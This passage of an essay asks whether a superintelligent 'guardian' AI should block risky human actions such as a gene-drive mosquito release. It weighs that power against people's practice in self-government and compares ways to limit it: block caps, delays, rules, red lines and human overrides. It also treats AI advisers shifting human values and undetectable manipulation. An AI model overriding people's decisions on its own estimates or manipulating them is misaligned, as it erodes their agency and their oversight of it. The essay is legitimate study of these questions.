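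The forest model also has only one irreversible choice. If enough blocks can permanently destroy people's ability to govern themselves, waiting closes off an option too. Economists who study climate change face the same difficulty. Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, describes a tension between emitting less now, in case the damage proves irreversible, and investing less in pollution control, in case the money proves wasted and can't be recovered.

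Their results support both sides. Sims, in *Opposing Irreversibilities and Tipping Point Uncertainty*, reports that the economic irreversibility is often larger, which favours a more relaxed policy. He then re-examines that result for cases with an avoidable tipping point. Saphores and Carr find no simple rule when uncertainty is small, but conclude that when it is large enough, people should cut emissions immediately. This conclusion favours the guardian, which acts under great uncertainty about unprecedented actions. However, a country that wastes money on equipment can eventually pay to replace it, whereas the objector fears a loss that money cannot reverse.

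The two losses also differ in timing, since one fatal action ends everything at once, while any single early block does little to prevent a return to self-government. The guardian therefore has a reason to block freely at first and ease off well before the point of no return, because it will not know exactly where that point is.

Cass Sunstein made a related criticism of the precautionary principle in *Laws of Fear* (2005). In its strong form, the principle forbids any step that might cause serious harm. Sunstein objected that regulation and inaction can also cause serious harm, so the principle forbids every option. He argued that it seems to give guidance only because people notice some risks and overlook others. He still supported special precautions against catastrophe, as long as people also considered the harm the precautions might do. A guardian would meet this condition if it included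 *e* in its calculations, but not if it compared only *pL* with *c*.

### Insurance, self-government for its own sake, and domination

The value of *e* also depends on why practice matters. One reason is that people will need it if the guardian fails. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the guardian will fail at some point, and that the loss of practice makes such a failure 50 percentage points more likely to end civilisation. The expected loss is then 0.05*L*, or 50,000*c*. Spread evenly over 100,000 blocks, this comes to 0.5*c* each and raises the threshold from one in a million to 1.5 in a million. The guardian would still block the mosquito release. The more reliable the guardian is, the less practice matters for this reason, and if the guardian could never fail, practice would not matter for this reason at all.

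If people value running their own affairs for its own sake, making the guardian more reliable does not reduce the loss. Many adults would refuse to let someone else make all their important decisions, even someone who would decide better. Nations have accepted terrible losses for their independence, which suggests that people value self-government very highly. But those nations were usually fighting rulers who exploited them, and they expected some of their own people to survive and enjoy the result.

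In *Republicanism* (1997), the philosopher Philip Pettit defines freedom as non-domination, which means not being subject to anyone's power to interfere in one's choices at will. This definition gives a reason to object to the guardian that has nothing to do with practice. Sparrow's objection to friendly superintelligence comes from the same tradition.

This complaint about domination applies however often the guardian uses its veto. It is a reason not to create a guardian in the first place, but it doesn't help an existing guardian decide whether to make its next block, and no value of *e* can represent it. A guardian that halved its blocks to preserve people's practice in self-government would leave them just as dominated, and they would be governing themselves only as much as the guardian thought was good for them.

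Pettit thinks a law can interfere with people and still leave them free if they share control over it as equals, for example by voting and by challenging it in public and in court. A guardian would dominate people less if they could effectively contest or withdraw its veto. But defenders of a guardian want one partly because people might misjudge which actions are safe, and the more control people have over the veto, the more often they will be able to overrule it by mistake.

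### Making agency an explicit goal

The competent-guardian reply assumes that the guardian would aim to preserve people's practice once it foresaw the loss. Catalin Mitelut, Ben Smith and Peter Vamplew doubt that ordinary alignment would give it this aim. In *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, they argue that simplifying what people want may be an easier way for an AI system to satisfy their intentions than solving their problems. They therefore want designers to make preserving human agency a separate goal, which the system weighs alongside its other goals.

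Simulations by Mitelut and colleagues show how a small influence can build up. A simulated person chooses repeatedly among four actions that are equally rewarding in the long run. When only random events change how much the person values each action, all four remain in use over 10,000 choices. When an AI adviser is added, it recommends whichever action it estimates the person values most, and each recommendation slightly raises that value. Although the adviser's influence is only a two-hundredth as strong as the random events, the person ends up choosing one action almost exclusively. Restricting the adviser to the person's original values reduces the effect but does not prevent it. A fixed limit on how far the adviser may change the values preserves more of the choices, a result the researchers call trivial. The adviser only makes recommendations, so the simulations are evidence about repeated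 influence and not about vetoes.

One proposed measure of a person's agency adds up the value of all the worthwhile goals open to her. Because a large gain in one goal could make up for the complete loss of another in a simple sum, the measure also multiplies the value of any goal that has become less attainable by a penalty factor. This penalty fails in the case it is most meant to prevent. Suppose someone has three goals worth 10 each, and an action raises one to 25 and eliminates another. The simple sum rises from 30 to 35. The penalised sum is also 35, because the penalty factor multiplies the eliminated goal's remaining value, which is zero. A guardian could avoid this by applying the penalty to the amount lost. If it subtracted the lost 10 a second time, the total would fall to 25 and it would reject the action.

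The size of the penalty also matters. Mitelut and colleagues allow that perhaps no economic gain could outweigh a loss of agency. A guardian that ranked practice in self-government above survival in the same way could never block anything. The penalty therefore has to be finite, and whoever sets it must decide how many lives a given amount of self-government is worth.

Mitelut and colleagues concede that nobody may be able to compute the effects of an action on everyone's future agency. They suggest checking each action against the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as a practical substitute. This would rule out a guardian that imprisoned its critics, but probably not one that blocked too many mosquito releases. Article 21 gives everyone the right to take part in the government of their country, and villagers who can still vote, argue and petition after a block have arguably kept that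 right. Because each action is checked separately, a thousand blocks could all pass the test while the right meant less and less in practice.

They also argue that people's sense of control is a poor guide to how much they have, because people can feel in control of their lives after losing most of their influence over them. They therefore want AI systems to gradually take over judging how actions affect human agency. A guardian AI would then decide both which human plans to block and how much harm its blocks had done.

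## Ways to protect people with fewer blocks

People could also impose limits on the guardian's power to block actions, so that they would not have to rely on its own estimate of the harm its blocks do. Every such limit lets some dangerous actions through. A limit's value depends on how much practice in self-government it preserves relative to the danger it adds.

### A limit, or a price that rises

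Suppose 1,000 risky actions come up each year and people allow the guardian only 100 blocks. The other 900 actions go ahead, and those involved practise every step from noticing a problem to revising the plan. But if each action carries the same one-in-100,000 risk of catastrophe as the mosquito release, together they add a risk of 0.9 per cent every year, or about 59 per cent over a century.

A limit works much better when a few actions carry most of the danger. If ten of the 1,000 actions each have a risk of one in 1,000 and the rest each have a risk of one in 500,000, a limit of ten blocks removes 83 per cent of the danger. The mosquito release would go ahead, because the guardian would save its blocks for actions a hundred times as risky. But if the guardian used its last block in November, it could not stop a fatal action in December. Anyone planning such an action could wait until the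 blocks ran out or use them up with decoys.

A risk threshold that rises with each block avoids this. People could decide in advance that the first block each year requires a risk of at least one in a million, the second at least two in a million, and so on. The guardian would stop the mosquito release only if it had made fewer than ten blocks that year, but it could stop an action with a risk of one in 1,000 even after hundreds of blocks. Like a limit, a rising threshold protects people poorly when the risks are all alike. With 1,000 actions as risky as the release, the guardian would stop ten and allow 990.

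Whether the guardian blocked the release would also depend on its place in the queue, which has nothing to do with how dangerous it is. A separate threshold for blocking each ministry's plans would be better for practice, since it would rise fastest for the officials who had lost the most practice. But a ministry could then raise its threshold by proposing several reckless plans before the one it wanted.

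### Warnings and delays

A guardian could also warn people and leave the decision to them. British judges do something similar when they declare that an Act of Parliament conflicts with human rights, because the Act stays in force unless Parliament changes it. In *The Relation Between Political Constitutionalism and Weak-Form Judicial Review*, Tushnet argues that rulings a legislature can reject are still useful. Courts can use them to point out a problem hidden in the details of a complex law, or an outdated law that nobody has found time to repeal. He calls this kind of review "forgiving", because legislators can correct a court's mistake.

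In the mosquito example, the guardian would publish its estimate and reasons, and the ministry would decide. That preserves every part of the officials' practice in self-government and gives them more to deliberate about. The added danger depends on how often they ignore the warnings. If they ignored one warning in five, regardless of the size of the risk, a fifth of the danger that vetoes would have prevented would return.

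Officials might soon ignore more than that. Even if the guardian's estimates were right, they could disregard 100 warnings about risks of one in 100,000 and have a 99.9 per cent chance of avoiding harm. They would conclude from experience that the warnings were worthless. If they instead obeyed every warning without thinking, they would get no more practice than under a veto, although they would still have to answer for the decision.

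A compulsory delay is harder to ignore. The guardian could hold up the release for a year and then let the ministry choose. With the earlier figures, a year's delay does harm *c* and the release carries an expected loss of 10*c*, so the delay is worthwhile if, when there is a fatal flaw, a year of study has more than a one in ten chance of exposing it. The officials would act and see the results a year later than planned, and they'd have a good reason to do the extra fieldwork. But a study with only a one in ten chance of finding the flaw leaves nine-tenths of the original danger, and a guardian that could keep renewing the delay would have a veto again.

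### Trials in which mistakes are real but limited

Specialists in intellectual disability have long seen people lose practice because others protect them. In *The Dignity of Risk and the Mentally Retarded* (the title uses the standard term of its day), Perske (1972) described a study tour of Sweden and Denmark. He argued that overprotection damages people's dignity and keeps them from developing, and that they should have a "fair and prudent share" of risk.

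Some clubs in Stockholm had both college students and young people with intellectual disabilities as members. To become full members, the young people with disabilities had to learn to get from home to a clubroom in the city centre on their own. The club sometimes met in an unfamiliar district and expected everyone to get home alone. On a day out at an amusement park, the leaders might pretend to be called away. A boarding school let its pupils look after themselves for a weekend and then discuss how it had gone. The pupils made real decisions and lived with the results, but a mistake usually led to no more than a few unpleasant hours.

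Perske also tells of a ten-year-old boy who got lost in freezing woods near the institution where he lived. Two teenage residents asked to join the search, waited for permission through official channels, and then found him. The staff realised they could have called on 75 other teenagers. The story supports keeping people in practice in case their protectors need help, though it is only one incident. His other evidence is also limited, because he reported what he saw on a sympathetic visit and did not compare injuries or skills with those in more protective places.

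A ministry could test its mosquitoes in similar stages. It could start with insects that have no gene drive, as the team in Burkina Faso did, so that the genetic change would not spread by itself. Villagers would see whether the ministry kept its promises, and officials would have to answer for anything that went wrong. To test the drive itself, the ministry could then release a few drive-carrying insects on a remote island. The guardian should allow this trial as long as the chance of escape was below one in ten. If the chance was one in 100, the trial would carry a hundredth of the full release's risk, or one in ten million.

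The main danger is misjudging the containment, as American scientists misjudged the Castle Bravo explosion. A gene drive spreads by itself, so a few insects on a boat might be enough to start a full release.

The guardian would also learn little from a successful trial about a risk as small as one in 100,000, so it might approve one island trial after another and never approve the full release. The officials would become good at running trials but get no practice in running a national programme.

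### Support instead of guardianship

According to the Institute on Community Integration's *40 Big Ideas*, the right to take risks is now a foundation of the movement for disabled people's self-determination. That right is also relevant to guardianship, in which a court gives someone else the power to make a person's decisions. Under supported decision-making, the person chooses supporters who explain the options and help her communicate her choice, but she makes the decision herself. Advocate Health, an American hospital group, describes this as an alternative to guardianship for some people and recommends combining it with training and safeguards against serious harm.

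A guardian AI could work the same way. It would explain the evidence to the villages, help the biosafety agency look for flaws in the drive, and let the ministry decide, keeping its veto for the gravest dangers. The added risk would depend on where people set the guardrail. If they set it at one in a million, the guardian would still block the release, so the design would change only the quality of the discussion beforehand.

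The support could also reduce the practice in self-government it was meant to protect. If a superintelligence provided it, manipulation would be hard to detect, and even an honest superintelligence might be so persuasive that officials always took its advice.

The dignity of risk also covers fewer cases than the objector needs. Perske's argument supports letting people take risks that fall on themselves, but it does not give them a right to endanger everyone else. Someone who takes the wrong bus home mostly inconveniences herself, whereas a village that releases a gene drive puts other countries at risk.

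Perske's argument gives people a reason to question a guardian's low opinion of them. In *What Du Bois and I Know About Dignity of Risk*, Garland-Thomson (2022) returns to his article and calls for humility in medical predictions, especially about people with disabilities. A guardian should be similarly cautious about predicting that officials will mishandle a release if it has never let them run one.

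### Rules that people can learn

In *Free to Optimize*, Yudkowsky proposes replacing individual interventions with stable rules. He once thought it foolish for judges to follow old decisions, since later judges know more. He changed his mind when he learned that the purpose was to make the law predictable, so that people could sign contracts and plan their lives. Nobody prays to gravity to ignore their aeroplane, he adds, because people understand how gravity works and use it for their own purposes. He would like a world with better rules of that kind and no "meddling gods".

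A guardian could announce, for example, that nobody may release a gene drive that can spread indefinitely, but that anyone may release one that dies out within twenty generations. A ministry would then not spend three years arguing about a release it could never carry out. It could design a permitted drive, release it without asking, and see what happened. Officials would keep all their practice in making decisions outside the forbidden class.

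The rule would miss some dangers that the guardian could have caught by examining each case. Even without counting the value of practice in self-government, the rule would do more good than harm if the actions it newly allowed had an average risk below one in a million. Counting the practice it preserved would justify a somewhat higher risk.

Rules that are both safe and simple would be hard to write. Yudkowsky admits that modern legal systems fail his test, because nobody can know all the regulations. One commenter on his essay suggests a constitutional requirement that a person be able to read the whole of the law in a month. Another objects that the rules people want depend on complicated everyday concepts, so applying them might itself require a mind. "Do nothing that might end civilisation" is a short rule, but a ministry could not use it to decide about a gene drive. A further reply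 in the discussion is that judges' reasoning is complicated too, and people can predict it only because they think in similar ways. People could not predict a superintelligence in this way, so its rules would have to refer to things a biosafety agency could check, such as how many generations a drive lasts.

New technology would make any set of rules harder to maintain. If the guardian added a rule for each invention, the list would eventually be too long to learn. If it made exceptions, it would again be intervening case by case.

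### A red line and someone to enforce it

Knaus and Martin looked for a way to grant emergency powers without letting them spread as the Bonn powers had. They found one in Niccolò Machiavelli's account of the Roman dictator, an official who received exceptional powers in a crisis. Machiavelli thought republics needed such an office because their ordinary institutions were too slow in an emergency. But he also thought conflict between citizens had made Rome stronger.

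Knaus and Martin conclude that people must define the emergency by concrete circumstances that others can verify, such as armed paramilitaries, and that someone other than the dictator must monitor and enforce that limit. In their account, a Roman dictator had powers only in specified areas and for at most six months. If he stayed longer, he became an outlaw, and anyone could remove him without fear of prosecution.

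A red line at a risk of one in a million would fail the first condition, because nobody else could check the guardian's estimate. A line around organisms that spread a genetic change by themselves would pass. It would cover the mosquito release but not an insecticide campaign, whatever the guardian suspected. People would keep practicing self-government on everything outside the line, but they would have no protection there from hidden dangers, which a guardian is best placed to notice.

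Knaus and Martin also wanted to bar the High Representative from intervening wherever local courts or procedures could deal with the problem. The biosafety agency can refuse permission for a release, so under this rule the guardian would have to take its evidence to the agency. People would have governed themselves if the agency then refused permission, but if it was not persuaded, the release would go ahead with none of the risk removed.

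The second condition is much harder to meet. "No mission should be relied upon to impose limits on itself," Knaus and Martin write, but a superintelligence might be too powerful for anyone else to limit. Rome faced the same problem once its dictators commanded loyal armies. Sulla took the office without a time limit in 82 BC, and Caesar made himself dictator for life in 44 BC. People would therefore have to build in the limit before the guardian gained its power. For instance, they could allow it only to request blocks and leave human officers to carry them out, though the officers might refuse a justified request or act too late.

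### Expiry dates and a power to override

Canada has tried both an expiry date and a power to overrule the courts. Its 1982 Charter of Rights and Freedoms lets the federal parliament or a province declare that a law will operate "notwithstanding" certain rights. The declaration lapses after five years unless legislators renew it. Tushnet concluded in 1995 that this clause had not stopped legislators and voters from leaving constitutional questions to judges.

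The later record shows that such a power can fail to produce practice, either because legislatures rarely use it or because they use it automatically. *The Constrained Override* (2024), a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, reports that the federal parliament had never used the clause, and that legislatures outside Quebec had used it only three times before 2018. Politicians may have feared that voters would accuse them of taking away rights. Quebec, by contrast, put the clause into all its laws until 1985, so using it required no argument about any particular law.

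Sometimes the clause did lead people to argue about a law and revise it. After the Supreme Court struck down Quebec's ban on signs in languages other than French, the province used the clause to keep the ban for outdoor signs only. In 1993, after criticism from a United Nations committee, it allowed other languages outdoors too, as long as French was more prominent. In 2022 Ontario used the clause to forbid a strike by school workers. They walked out anyway, other unions pledged support, and the government repealed the law.

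Provinces now use the clause more often. CityNews' *Supreme Court of Canada upholds most of Quebec's secularism law* (2026) lists its use since 2019 in laws on transgender youth, strikes and political advertising. It also reports that on 27 November 2026 the court upheld most of Quebec's secularism law, including its ban on religious symbols for teachers, police officers and judges. The head of the school board that challenged the ban called this "the end of the legal road" and promised to make it an election issue, since Quebec's use of the clause comes up for renewal in 2029. According to the law firm Torys' *Notwithstanding, But Not Without Scrutiny* (2026), four of the seven judges held that courts may still declare that a law protected by the clause violates rights. Legislators would then hear the court's reasons but keep the final decision.

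None of this overturns Tushnet's finding, because legislators can use the notwithstanding clause more often without thinking harder about rights. Western Standard's *Senator pushes ahead with bill to restrict notwithstanding clause* quotes a senator who believes Canadians are "largely ignorant" of it. In his later article, Tushnet is more favorable to rulings that legislators can reject, but he concedes that courts will still sometimes have the last word, because a slim majority may not be enough to overcome inertia. *The Constrained Override* proposes letting American legislators override a ruling only after the court has issued it, so that they have to respond to the court's reasons.

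On that model, the guardian would block the mosquito release and explain why, and a parliament could lift the block after publishing its answer. The politicians would practise deliberating, deciding and answering for the result. But Canada's time limit works because legislators can let a law lapse after five years, and nobody can recall released mosquitoes. An expiry date would be more useful on the block, as long as people had to approve any renewal, because a guardian that could renew its own blocks would do so without effort.

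Who holds the override also matters. If each of 200 countries had an independent 1 per cent chance of lifting a particular block, the chance that at least one would lift it would be 87 per cent. *The Constrained Override* would give the power only to the national legislature, not to the states, and a danger that crosses borders calls for an even wider body. The villages would then have little say. Even a careful body would add risk. If it lifted one in ten of the 100,000 blocks in the earlier example, and those were no safer than the rest, the chance of catastrophe would be about 10 per cent.

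### When only a block will do

Most of these designs could fail for some actions. For example, during a deadly epidemic, a health ministry might want to release a vaccine that spreads from person to person like a virus. Nobody could contain it or test it on a small scale, because it is meant to spread, and it would be useless if the ministry waited. The guardian estimates a one in 100,000 risk that the vaccine will mutate and destroy civilisation.

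| Design | What happens to the vaccine |
|---|---|
| Yearly limit | The guardian blocks it if it has a block left |
| Rising price | The guardian blocks it if it has made fewer than ten blocks that year |
| Warning, or support without a guardrail | The ministry decides |
| One-year delay | The delay has the same effect as a block |
| Contained trial first | The guardian blocks it, because no trial is possible |
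| Published rule or red line | The guardian blocks it if the rule covers organisms that spread by themselves |
| Human override | The block stands unless people lift it in time |

The urgency is also a reason to allow the vaccine. By the earlier calculation, a vaccine that would save more than 80,000 lives should go ahead, unless the guardian also counts future generations. A block is easiest to justify for urgent actions with less at stake, such as an experiment that depends on a rare natural event.

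The number of actions in this class depends on how often the three difficulties occur together. Suppose that one in ten of the 100,000 risky actions cannot be contained, one in ten cannot be tried on a small scale, and one in ten cannot wait. Then 100 actions have all three features if the features are unrelated, and 10,000 do if they always coincide. Anything that spreads by itself probably cannot be contained or tried on a small scale, but urgency usually has separate causes, so a figure near 1,000 is more plausible on these assumptions.

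The class could be larger for the worst dangers, because they need better containment. An island trial of the mosquitoes is acceptable if the chance of escape is less than one in ten. If an organism had a one in ten chance of ending civilisation once it escaped, containment would have to fail less than once in 100,000 trials, and few laboratories could show that theirs was so reliable. A superintelligence might build better laboratories, which would make the class smaller. Even 1,000 blocks in a century would hardly affect most people, but if nearly all of them fell on researchers who study self-spreading organisms, that field could lose most of its practice in self-government.
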